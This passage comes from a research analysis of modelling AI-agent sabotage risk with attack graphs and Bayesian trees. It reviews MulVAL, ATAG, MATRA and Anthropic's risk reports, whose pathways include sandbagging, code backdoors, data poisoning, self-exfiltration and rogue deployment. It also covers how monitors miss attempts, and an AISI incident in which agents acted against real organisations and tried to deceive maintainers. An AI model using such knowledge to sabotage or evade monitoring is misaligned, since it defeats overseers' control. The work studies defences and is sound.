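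Recording the state of a whole network can make an attack graph very large, because a system described by *n* yes-or-no facts has up to 2ⁿ states. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) tried Sheyner's tool on a network of ten machines with five weaknesses each. It took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with ten million edges.

Their alternative gives a node to each fact rather than to each combination of facts. It builds on MulVAL, a program that Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) had introduced the year before in *MulVAL*. The program applies general rules to facts about machines, users and permissions to derive what an attacker could do. Under one rule, an attacker who can modify a user's files can gain that user's privileges, since the user may later run a program that the attacker has changed. On a real network with hundreds of users, MulVAL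 found a violation of the access policy, which the administrators then fixed.

Similar rules for the falsified result would be:

- if the agent has write access and alters a figure, the file is false;
- if the agent misstates the result, the summary is false;
- if the file or the summary is false and the reviewer misses it, a falsified result reaches the decision;
- if the file is false and a later project relies on it, the project starts from a wrong figure.

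The first three rules reproduce the tree. The fourth adds a new harm without repeating the steps that lead to a false file. Ou and colleagues say this kind of graph shows why an attack can happen, whereas a graph of states shows how. The size of the first kind grows only polynomially with the network, and they generated graphs for fully connected networks of 1,000 machines on an ordinary computer of the time. Listing every path through such a graph can still take exponential time.

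The saving comes partly from assuming that an attacker keeps whatever they gain. That assumption is reasonable for an intruder who has copied a password, but less so for an AI agent whose permissions may expire at the end of a task. A graph built this way may combine two permissions that the agent never holds at the same time, and so include attacks that cannot happen. To rule those out, an analyst has to put time or state back into the model, at least for the permissions that change.

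### Updating the graph on evidence

A Bayesian attack graph adds a table of probabilities to each node. The table gives the node's probability for every combination of outcomes among its parents, which are the nodes with arrows leading into it. The probability of a complete set of outcomes is the product of the matching entries:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = ∏ P(*x*ᵢ | parents of *x*ᵢ).

No node may be its own ancestor, so the analyst has to deal with loops first. The tables can represent dependences that a basic attack tree cannot, such as two falsifications being easier to notice than one. If the reviewer misses a single falsification with probability 0.2, but misses both with probability only 0.1 when the file and the summary are both false, the chance of harm in the example falls from 0.088 to 0.082.

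In *An empirical study of a vulnerability metric aggregation method* (2011), Zhang, Ou and colleagues made a closely related calculation on MulVAL graphs and found an unexpected dependence between steps. An intruder who exploits a flaw on one machine will almost certainly be able to exploit the same flaw on another. If the chance of exploiting it on the first machine is 0.6, the chance of exploiting it on both is therefore close to 0.6, rather than the 0.36 that multiplying gives. They corrected the graph by giving both steps a common parent representing knowledge of how to exploit the flaw. The same correction would apply to an AI agent writing false summaries, since an agent that can write one convincing false summary can probably write another.

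A Bayesian graph also lets the analyst revise the probabilities after observing something. Suppose a log shows that somebody changed the results file after the tests ended, but not who did it or why. People sometimes make legitimate corrections, so the entry proves nothing by itself. Assume that the log would contain such an entry with probability 0.9 if the agent had altered a figure and 0.1 if it had not. Before anyone reads the log, the probability that the agent has altered a figure is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, because it needs write access and must use it. Bayes' rule gives

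P(altered | entry) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

The evidence also changes the probabilities of the nodes on either side. The probability that the agent has write access rises from 0.5 to about 0.81, because the agent could not have made the change without that access. If the reviewer has not seen the log and still misses a falsification with probability 0.2, the probability of harm rises from 0.088 to about 0.157. The probability of a misstated summary stays at 0.3, because the log entry provides no evidence about it.

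If the evaluator then checks the permissions and finds that the agent has no write access, somebody else must have made the change, and the chance of harm drops to 0.06, the probability of {*c*, *d*}. All these probabilities depend on the starting values. If the initial probability that the agent had altered a figure were 0.001 instead of 0.2, the same log entry would raise it only to about 0.009.

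### Applications to AI agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to applications in which several AI agents pass work to one another. The graph's nodes are facts, rules and goals. The facts cover which agents communicate, which tools they can use, which model each runs on and which safeguards are missing. A goal is something the attacker gains, such as influence over a particular agent. Information on the models' weaknesses comes from a database the team compiled, which has 44 records on 37 model versions and includes success rates where the original studies reported them.

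ATAG scores an agent's risk by multiplying the number of its interactions by the success rate of the attacks against it. To score a path, it multiplies the values that feed into each rule and, where several rules lead to the same goal, takes the highest-scoring one. This is essentially the most-likely-attack calculation, and it has the same problem with shared steps. In one of the team's two applications, an email assistant, the final goal depends on the first weakness directly and through three other chains. The multiplication would count that weakness four times, so if its probability were 0.6, it would contribute a factor of about 0.13 to the score instead of 0.6.

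The other application was a trip planner with three agents in sequence. In both applications, a small weakness in the first agent led through the others to a serious outcome, either private data leaving the system or a traveller receiving dangerous directions. The graphs contained all the attacks that Gandhi and colleagues had demonstrated, but this is a modest result because they had written the rules with those attacks in mind. They give no computed risk scores for either application. The attacker in both cases is an outsider who supplies text that an agent reads.

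*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses attack trees instead of graphs. The root of each tree is a harm to the business. Below it are the attacker's objectives, then the techniques for achieving them, then the places in the system where each technique would work. Analysts rate likelihoods as low, moderate or high. They give each objective the rating of the most likely way to achieve it, and when several objectives must all succeed, they use the lowest of their ratings. They then combine likelihood with impact into a risk score from 1 to 9.

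The case study is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages. In one scenario, a developer uses it to help run an online booking business. The risk that a malicious customer obtains other customers' data scored 9. Cutting off network access for the commands the agent runs left the score at 9, because the agent had other outgoing channels. Also restricting who could receive its emails and cleaning its outgoing messages lowered the score to 3. In another scenario, with no attacker, the agent could corrupt booking records by mistake. This risk scored 6, and giving the agent read-only access to the database lowered it to 3.

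The first result illustrates well why a safeguard needs checking against every route, but the scores are coarse. The same rule gives 0.2 for the probabilities in the falsified-result example, more than twice the correct 0.088. Withdrawing write access would leave that figure at 0.2, although the true chance of harm would fall to 0.06. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can also underestimate risk when several moderate paths add up, and they recommend looking at the full set of routes alongside the score. The threat sources in the case study are outsiders and accidents. MATRA's general list also includes insiders, but not an AI agent that means to do harm.

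*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, proposes a causal threat graph. Its nodes are stages in the agent's processing or states of the system, and an arrow between two nodes means that the first can influence the second. The survey finds broad agreement that malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input are attackers' main entry point and that agents should have as few privileges as possible.

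The survey defines a score called "privilege escalation distance", the smallest number of arrows between any untrusted input and any privileged action. A larger distance is supposed to mean more barriers. But every arrow normally counts as one, so three weak barriers score better than a single strong one. The survey's five kinds of adversary include malicious insiders but not the agent itself.

### When the agent is the attacker

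An attack graph for an outsider starts with the steps for gaining access. A graph for an AI agent can omit those steps because the agent already has an account, tools and a task that gives it reasons to use them. Most of the remaining steps are actions the agent has permission to take. Phillips and Swiler's 1998 method partly allows for this. It covers attackers inside the network, and once an intruder controls a normal user's account, it also includes that user's ordinary actions as edges.

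An agent can cause harm through permitted actions, which changes what counts as a goal in an attack graph. Ou and colleagues designed MulVAL to look for violations of an access policy, which forbids anything it does not allow. An agent that falsifies a figure in a file it may edit violates no such policy, so a search for violations would miss it. The analyst has to name the harmful outcome, such as a false figure in the file at the time of the decision, and ask whether permitted actions can lead to it.

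The probabilities also mean something different when the attacker is an AI agent with legitimate access. For an outsider, the number on an edge is mainly the chance that an attack technique works. A permitted action nearly always works, so the uncertainty is about whether the agent would choose it, whether it could carry out the whole plan and whether anyone would notice. Distance in the graph is also less informative, because if the agent is the untrusted starting point, every privileged action it may take directly is one edge away, however dangerous or trivial.

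An analyst can still remove edges by taking away permissions that the agent does not need. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, propose a way to find these permissions. They give a model test questions based on its intended job and, for each wrong answer, work out which permissions the model would need to act on it. The candidates for removal are *H* \ *N*, the permissions that these harmful actions need (*H*) minus those that the correct action needs (*N*).

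Their example is an assistant that summarises classified notes, some lines of which have no classification marking. The assistant should suggest markings for a person to confirm and leave the unmarked lines out of the summary. The three wrong responses could hide material unnecessarily or reveal it to someone without clearance. They remove two of ten permissions: adding markings to the notes, and summarising unmarked lines. This blocks all three wrong responses but still allows the correct one. The example is hypothetical, and they did not test a model on it.

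The reliance on wrong answers is the weak point for sabotage, because an agent that intends harm may answer every test question correctly. An evaluator could avoid this by starting from the harms in an attack graph instead of the model's mistakes, and then making the same comparison with the permissions the job requires. In the falsified-result example, the agent has to run the tests and write the summary, but it doesn't need to change the results afterwards. Removing its permission to change them eliminates {*a*, *b*, *c*}. The permission to write the summary belongs to both *H* and *N*, so {*c*, *d*} remains unless ordinary software copies the result instead of the agent.

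### Size and automatic generation

Nobody could draw the attack graph of a large network by hand, and Sheyner and Wing considered even typing in a description of the network unrealistic for more than a few machines. Their toolkit could take much of that description from programs that scan machines for software, connections and known flaws. An agent's tools and permissions are often available in configuration files, so a program could collect them in a similar way.

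The rules are harder to automate. A scanner can report that an agent may edit a file, but not that a wrong figure in the file would change a release decision. In ATAG, people still write the rules that connect one weakness to the next. An agent's possible actions also have no obvious list. Permission to run code is one fact in a configuration file, but it covers any program the agent can write. The analyst has to group these programs by their effects, such as altering the results or sending data outside. Groups that are too broad will make almost everything in the graph lead to harm, and groups that are too narrow will make the graph too large to use.

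One way to limit the size is to build only the part that matters for a particular incident. In *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis*, Eze, Ali and colleagues (2026) start from partial sightings of an intruder whose goal is unknown. Their program works out where the intruder could have reached in the time available, ranks the likely targets and discards everything not on a feasible path to the chosen one. It then converts what is left into an attack tree. They tried it on an office building, an industrial complex and a network of connected devices.

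The ranking depends on how much weight the analyst gives to a target's strategic value. The program's choice of target was stable when that weight was at least 20% in the building and at least 50% in the industrial complex. The choice was also sensitive to the values the analyst assigned to the targets. An evaluator could use the same approach to work out which harms an AI agent could still cause after one suspicious action, but would first have to decide how much each harm matters.

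A language model could help write the rules by reading a description of an agent's tools and suggesting what combinations of them would make possible. A logic program such as MulVAL could then derive each path from rules that people can inspect. This would catch errors in reasoning, but it would not reveal a missing rule. If the model that writes the rules resembles the agent under test, it may overlook paths that the evaluators need to find, or leave them out on purpose. Evaluators would therefore need a separate source of paths to compare with its draft.

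## Which routes to sabotage have been written down, and what do the lists leave out?

Anthropic's risk reports contain the most developed public list of routes to sabotage. They name several pathways from an AI agent's actions to a serious harm, and evaluators can compare a generated attack graph with them. Since 2025, Anthropic has hardly changed the list but has changed the argument it bases on it.

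### From nine pathways to eight

In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) described nine pathways to catastrophe and judged how hard each would be for its model Claude Opus 4. Its criteria included frequency, which is how often the agent would have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe through that pathway, and complexity, which is the difficulty of the hardest single action.

| Pathway | What the agent would do | Frequency | Complexity |
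|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | deliberately do safety research a little worse than it could, many times | high | low |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | spoil or falsify a few important results | low | high |
| Code backdoors | leave weaknesses in code for later misaligned models | low | high |
| Data poisoning | alter training data so that a later model pursues a bad goal | moderate | moderate |
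| Leaks | publish the developer's confidential information | low | low |
| Self-exfiltration | copy itself out of the company and operate elsewhere | low | high |
| Rogue internal deployment | keep running inside the company without permission | moderate | high |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | undermine research at another well-funded developer | varied | varied |
| Sabotage in governments | undermine the decisions of a major government | high | moderate |

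Each of the nine routes ends in an intermediate outcome that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic found it more productive to study these outcomes than the catastrophes that might follow. The falsified test result would be a small case of targeted sabotage.

For each pathway, Anthropic listed the factors that make it unlikely and rated them weak, moderate or strong. Against diffuse sandbagging, it rated the model's lack of inclination as strong and monitoring as weak. It noted that people took part in every critical piece of safety research, so sandbagging would probably at most triple the time a given experiment took. Against self-exfiltration, it rated monitoring as strong.

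Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* and its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, keep eight of the nine pathways and drop leaks. The August 2026 report lists the same eight. Leaks were the pathway Anthropic had felt least able to rule out, but also the furthest from direct catastrophic harm. They may have been dropped because the February *Risk Report* prioritizes sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by a large proportion, for example by half or more. Leaks were also the only pathway rated low on both frequency and complexity. The remaining eight are therefore mostly those for which Anthropic's general argument, that the agent would have to do something difficult or do it often, works best.

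That argument has also weakened as models have improved. In 2025, Anthropic pointed out that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. By February 2026, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. It also said the model worked inside the company both with and without human operators. A "high complexity" rating from 2025 is therefore less reassuring for Opus 4.6.

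Other organisations have studied parts of the same subject. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk of rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It has also reviewed Anthropic's reports.

### The August 2026 model

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August puts the argument into a formal model. Risk is the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that remains after safeguards have done their work. Anthropic first splits it into three parts:

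*R* = *R*(covered) + *R*(uncovered) + *R*(engineered).

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises naturally and causes harm through one of the eight pathways. Uncovered risk comes from misalignment that also arises naturally but causes harm through some other pathway. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI model introduced on purpose, whatever the pathway.

Anthropic then divides covered risk by the kind of misalignment behind it:

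*R*(covered) = *R*(known) + *R*(unknown pervasive) + *R*(unknown context-dependent).

Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it probably exists. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing ought to reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Each of the three terms is a product:

*R*(kind) = *p* × *h* × *u*,

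where *p* is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic argues for verbal ratings of these factors instead of numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Occurrence (*p*) | Harm if it occurs (*h*) | Fraction unmitigated (*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high | low | low |
| Unknown pervasive | very low | no rating | somewhat low |
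| Unknown context-dependent | low, taken together with *h* | low, taken together with *p* | low |

The "high" in the table reflects misbehaviour that Anthropic has already seen in its models and doesn't consider catastrophic.

An attack tree for the same risk would have an OR gate at the root, with the eight pathways beneath it. Each pathway would have an AND gate under it, because the agent must be inclined to take the pathway, be able to complete it and get past the safeguards. Anthropic's model has a similar shape, with sums in place of OR gates and products in place of AND gates, but it differs from the tree in several ways that affect what an evaluator can do with the model.

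Anthropic's formula branches by the kind of misalignment, not by what the agent does, as an attack tree would. It uses the pathways only to separate covered from uncovered risk. Anthropic assesses each pathway elsewhere in the report, but the formula has no basic steps from which to derive minimal attacks or blocking sets.

The sums also add expected harms, not probabilities. In the falsified-result example, if a false file and a false summary each did one unit of separate damage, the expected damage would be 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10. If both lead to the same bad decision, the damage happens only once, so the expected damage is 0.088. Anthropic's sum avoids double counting as long as each harm belongs to exactly one kind of misalignment.

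The factor *u* also needs care because it is the share of harm that safeguards miss, not the share of incidents. Suppose safeguards stop nine incidents that would each have done 1 unit of harm but miss a tenth incident that does 91 units. They have stopped 90% of the incidents but only 9% of the harm, so *u* is 0.91, not 0.1. Counting the incidents a company caught could therefore make the risk look far too small.

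thezvi calls these formulas accounting identities, which are true but useful only to someone who can measure their terms. Anthropic had conceded in 2025 that it did not understand the pathways well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. Without numbers, a reader can't tell whether a "very low" multiplied by a "somewhat low" is smaller than a "low" multiplied by a "low". Replacing the words with experts' estimates would allow the calculation, but those estimates would have to be accurate.

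thezvi also doubts that the split between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment separates greater dangers from lesser ones. The context that brings out the misbehaviour could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a situation in which it has a lot to gain. Misalignment of that kind would appear rarely, but at the worst moments.

Much of the argument also rests on one claim, that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (the ability to undermine oversight on purpose). Anthropic treats the lack of observed sabotage as evidence that little is happening, which is valid only if models can't hide it. thezvi notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. In an attack tree, this claim would be a step shared by many branches.

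### The chain for mitigation

Anthropic gives its most detailed argument about safeguards for reversible harms from the company's internal use of its models. The argument leaves out diffuse sandbagging and applies to known or context-dependent misalignment. It has four links:

1. A model that tries to cause this kind of harm will probably try many times.
2. Many of those attempts will happen where a monitor can see them.
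3. The company will probably detect at least one.
4. Having detected one, the company will probably prevent the catastrophe.

The safeguards work only if all four links hold, so for the defender the chain is an AND gate. If we assume each link holds with probability 0.9, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole chain holds with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 and fails about a third of the time. For the whole chain to hold with probability 0.9, the links' probabilities would have to average about 0.974.

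The 0.9 is only an illustration, and detection could be much better or worse than that depending on the number of attempts. If a monitor catches each attempt with probability *d*, independently of the others, it catches at least one of *n* attempts with probability

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

With *d* = 0.1, this is 0.90 for 22 attempts but only 0.19 for two. Even a weak monitor can therefore be enough against an agent that has to act often. Anthropic similarly said in 2025 that catching a small share of targeted sabotage attempts would probably be sufficient. A weak monitor gives little protection against an agent that needs to succeed only once. It also gives less protection than these figures suggest if it misses every attempt for the same reason.

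Someone also has to recognise that the detected behaviour is a problem. thezvi objects that companies already see and tolerate some misbehaviour in their models, and that the dangerous kind may not look different enough to prompt a response. Companies could then mistake an early warning for ordinary overeagerness.

Detecting an incident can take months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which Anthropic reported in July, found three of the cases. It missed some transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January and was discovered only in August.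 Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The wider search suggests that there were few such incidents, but a monitor that takes seven months to find one may be too late to prevent the harm.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes another case, in which an agent working outside automated monitoring deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Staff learned of it from the deletion itself. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, so this was probably a mistake and not sabotage. The case still bears on the second link, because an intentional deletion in the same place would also have gone unnoticed until it happened.

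If the harm is irreversible, Anthropic may have no time to learn from a failed attempt. It expects such harms to come mainly through self-exfiltration or a rogue internal deployment, and argues that it would probably contain either one. thezvi is not convinced about self-exfiltration and sees no reason to presume that an escape by Anthropic's most capable model would do little harm.

Anthropic is also less confident about unknown pervasive misalignment, which it considers only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Even this may be too optimistic because, as thezvi points out, misalignment that is still unknown has already escaped detection, so safeguards that depend on detecting it have probably failed too. The right value of *u* is conditional on such a failure, and it could be much higher than the safeguards' ordinary record suggests.

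### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible" in February 2026 and "low" in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the main reason for the change was an incident during testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The formal model didn't produce the change. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because it had become less certain.

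thezvi would put the risk at "low" at least and leans towards "medium". He also notices that the claims are hard to reconcile with "very low" in any case. Anthropic rates engineered risk alone as "low", and a sum of expected harms can't be smaller than any of its parts. If the words mean the same thing throughout, the total has to be at least "low" before anyone considers the eight pathways.

METR has reviewed the reports at each stage, with varying access. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR agreed with the "very low" rating but criticised parts of the case for it. It also agreed with the rating for Opus 4.6. METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but that further analysis would improve the report in places.

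Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the August report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Reviewers working on these terms can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence Anthropic describes, but they can't check the evidence itself. To estimate independently how often a monitor misses something, for example, they would need access to the monitor or its records.

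METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different part of the report and used extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. That threshold concerns how much AI speeds up research, so the finding is of little use for assessing sabotage. It does show that a reviewer can accept a developer's overall rating and still dispute an important step in reaching it.

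### Missing branches

All these ratings assume that the eight pathways cover most of the risk. In the August report, Anthropic argues that the risk from other pathways is low because it has thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and these are the pathways it found. For each, it believes it has a strong case that the pathway is unlikely or that safeguards would interrupt it.

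The 2025 version of the argument requires less, because the list of pathways does not have to be complete. Anthropic called the pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance against catastrophic risk as a whole. It expected the great majority of the risk to pass through one of the listed outcomes, or through a similar one that the same factors would make unlikely.

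Attack trees make this idea more exact. Suppose a defender has prevented every step in a blocking set *B* for the listed attacks. An unlisted minimal attack *M* is also blocked if it shares at least one step with *B* (*M* ∩ *B* ≠ ∅). A list is representative in Anthropic's sense if most of the dangerous unlisted attacks meet this condition. In the falsified-result example, a perfect reviewer would block any unlisted way of falsifying the summary, but not a route that bypasses the review.

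thezvi's objection is that Anthropic built its case with these eight pathways in mind. Machine-learning researchers test a model on data that they held back during training, because good performance on the training data may not carry over. In the same way, success against eight known pathways would be good evidence about unlisted ones only if Anthropic had not designed its defences around the eight. An outside team could run a version of this test by writing its own list of pathways without seeing Anthropic's and then checking how many of them the existing safeguards would interrupt.

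People are also poor at noticing what a list omits. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978), using a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. They asked people to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. One group saw the full tree, with six specific branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees missing three of the specific branches. If these people had noticed what was missing, they would have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems".

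| Branch | Full tree | First shortened tree | Second shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |

Based on the full-tree group's answers, "all other problems" should have received 46.8 in the first shortened tree and 61.1 in the second, but it received 14.0 and 22.7. People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. Experienced car mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions, and directing people's attention to what might be missing only partly corrected the error. People also gave a branch more total weight when it was split in two.

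The experiment weakens one kind of evidence that Anthropic's list is complete. An analyst who reads its eight detailed pathways and feels that little is missing might well feel the same if an important ninth had been left out. The experiment doesn't show that the list is incomplete, since Anthropic's analysts wrote it themselves and spent far longer on it than people in an experiment spend on a tree. Readers may also give sabotage of safety research more weight because Anthropic splits it into a diffuse and a targeted pathway instead of listing it once.

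### An incident outside the list

The AISI incident is a small test of the list. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. It gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to see what the models could do at their best. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

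None of the eight pathways fits this case well. Code backdoors come closest, but that pathway concerns weaknesses left for future misaligned models, and this agent was trying to complete its assigned task. Self-exfiltration doesn't fit either, because no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. The target was not safety research, another AI developer or a government.

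The incident may still count as sabotage. The actions went against the institute's intent and would have caused harm if they had succeeded. It is less clear whether the agents acted deliberately in the relevant sense, because AISI can't yet say when they understood that they were affecting the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario.

Anthropic could fairly reply that its list covers only routes to catastrophe and that this incident was not one, so it doesn't refute the claim that catastrophic risk from routes outside the list is low. The incident does show that the list mostly assumes agents that want to undermine someone or gain independence. thezvi had objected that the threat model concentrates on intended harm and neglects harm an AI causes incidentally while pursuing something else. AISI's explanation fits the second kind: the agents kept looking for a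 way to solve a hard problem, and deceiving people was one of the ways they found.

The incident also shows why a tree should include the conditions around an agent as well as its motives. AISI names several that contributed, including open internet access, no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran, and no instruction to leave outsiders alone. Some task prompts were also misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge within the rules. That error can't have been necessary for the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. An analyst could test the other conditions by changing them one at a time. The rate of ten runs in 122 is a poor guide to how likely such behaviour is in ordinary use, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, in a set-up unlike a commercial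 product.

Anthropic responded by raising its overall rating, but evaluators can't tell from a higher rating alone what to test next. Changing the risk model would have been more informative. If the incident shows that AI models are more inclined to act without permission than Anthropic had thought, the probability of known misalignment, or the harm expected from it, should change. If it shows a new route, the list needs another branch.

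### Scenarios before scores

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (December 2025), SaferAI, a French non-profit for AI risk management, makes a more general case for writing down routes. It describes risk modelling as building scenarios that trace the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimating the likelihood and severity of each path. SaferAI argues that capability tests are valuable but insufficient without such scenarios. It recommends adapting methods from other industries, such as fault trees and Bayesian networks.

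In the AISI test, for example, a score on the challenge would have measured how well an agent could solve it, but not what an agent with internet access might do to strangers when it got stuck, because nobody had included strangers in the scenario. AISI now recommends that evaluators assume a capable model may act beyond its remit, and that they limit in advance how far it could go. Such limits help even when a scenario's writers have overlooked a branch, which they can do as easily as its readers.

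No published evaluation appears to compute a misaligned agent's risk from an attack tree. The closest tools, ATAG and MATRA, deal with outside attackers or accidents. Anthropic's reports deal with misaligned agents but rate the risk in words.

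## Where do the probabilities of the steps come from, and are they accurate?

Replacing Anthropic's "low" and "very low" with numbers would require a probability for every basic step in a sabotage tree, and nobody has one for most steps. Analysts who study human intruders have the same problem, despite decades of incidents to learn from. They fill the gaps with ranges, expert judgement and statistics on related attacks, and they have rarely compared the resulting figures with what attackers later did.

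### Missing and contradictory values

The probability of a whole attack is often easier to estimate than the probabilities of its steps, even though small steps are supposed to be easier to judge. Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018) observe in *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* that most companies can find out how often criminals skim bank cards, but may struggle to find out how often criminals use one particular kind of skimmer. Similarly, a company that uses AI agents might learn from later audits how many release decisions rested on a false figure, but not how often the agent falsified something or how often the reviewer missed it.

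They address this by treating the value of every node as an unknown and writing down everything the analyst knows about these values. The tree's own rules, such as multiplying at an AND gate, are hard constraints, which any solution must satisfy. Statistics and expert opinions are soft constraints, which a solution may violate if they contradict each other. A program then searches for values that fit all the constraints. If there are none, one version discards soft constraints until the rest are consistent. Another keeps them all but changes their numbers just enough to make them consistent.

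Buldas and colleagues tried this on a tree of fraud at cash machines, which had 20 nodes and historical figures for five of them. They added some general knowledge, such as that trapping a customer's card and trapping the cash are equally likely. This conflicted with the historical figures for the two, which were 0.0094 and 0.0150. The first version of the program discarded the 0.0150, and the second changed the figures to 0.0113 and 0.0131.

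| Node | Historical figures only | General knowledge added, one figure discarded | General knowledge added, figures adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fraud (the root) | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 |
| Gaining access to the machine | 0.0068 | 0.0093 | 0.0184 |
| Carrying out the fraud | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Stealing a card | 0.5 | 0.0078 | 0.0059 |

All three solutions have the same root value, but the probability of stealing a card varies by a factor of about 85. The falsified test result has the same ambiguity. Suppose audits put the probability of harm at 0.088. The agent might falsify something in 44% of cases and the reviewer miss 20% of the falsifications, or the agent might falsify something in 10% of cases and the reviewer miss 88%. A company would mainly need a better agent in the first situation and a better reviewer in the second, but it can't determine which situation it is in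 from the root value alone.

A consistent set of values can also be wrong, as Buldas and colleagues acknowledge. Their example contains what looks like a misplaced decimal point. They count 83 frauds at 300 machines over six years, which is 0.0461 per machine per year, but their calculation uses 0.0046. Both programs found values that fit the smaller figure. The data were only meant as an illustration, so the apparent error matters little here, but an analyst would have had no warning of a similar error in a real tree.

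### How errors grow along a chain

An analyst who doesn't trust a single value for a leaf can enter a range instead. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) does this with fuzzy numbers, which give each possible value a degree of confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose one step takes 3 hours (degree 1) or perhaps 2 (degree 0.4), and the next takes 5 hours (degree 1) or perhaps 6 (degree 0.6). To find the total time, the analyst adds every pair of values and gives each sum the lower of the pair's two degrees. If several pairs have the same sum, the highest degree counts. The total is 8 hours with degree 1, 9 with degree 0.6 and 7 with degree 0.4.

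The same rule applies to multiplying probabilities. Suppose the probability of *c*, the reviewer missing the falsification, is most plausibly 0.2 but could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. Suppose the probability of *d*, the agent misstating the result, is most plausibly 0.3 but could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.6. The probability of {*c*, *d*} is then most plausibly 0.06 but could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.24. The range for each leaf spans a factor of 4, so the range for the route spans a factor of 16.

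Dang and colleagues prove that the leaf-to-root algorithm handles fuzzy numbers correctly as long as no step is shared between branches, and they leave trees with shared steps to future work. To apply the algorithm to the falsified result, an analyst would have to use the shortened form of the tree, in which each step appears once.

Estimates for longer chains are less reliable, because relative errors multiply at an AND gate. An analyst who overestimates each of five steps by a factor of 1.5 overestimates the whole chain by a factor of 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6. If the analyst knows only that each step has a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, which looks reasonably informative, the chain's probability could be anywhere from 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 to 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01, a thousandfold range.

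These are worst cases, since they assume that every error is in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel out. The typical size of their combined logarithm grows with the square root of the number of errors, so five typical errors of a factor of 1.5 combine to a factor of about 1.5^√5 ≈ 2.5 instead of 7.6. But errors in an attack tree are often not independent, because one cautious analyst may have filled in the whole tree, or all the figures may come from tests with the same flaw.

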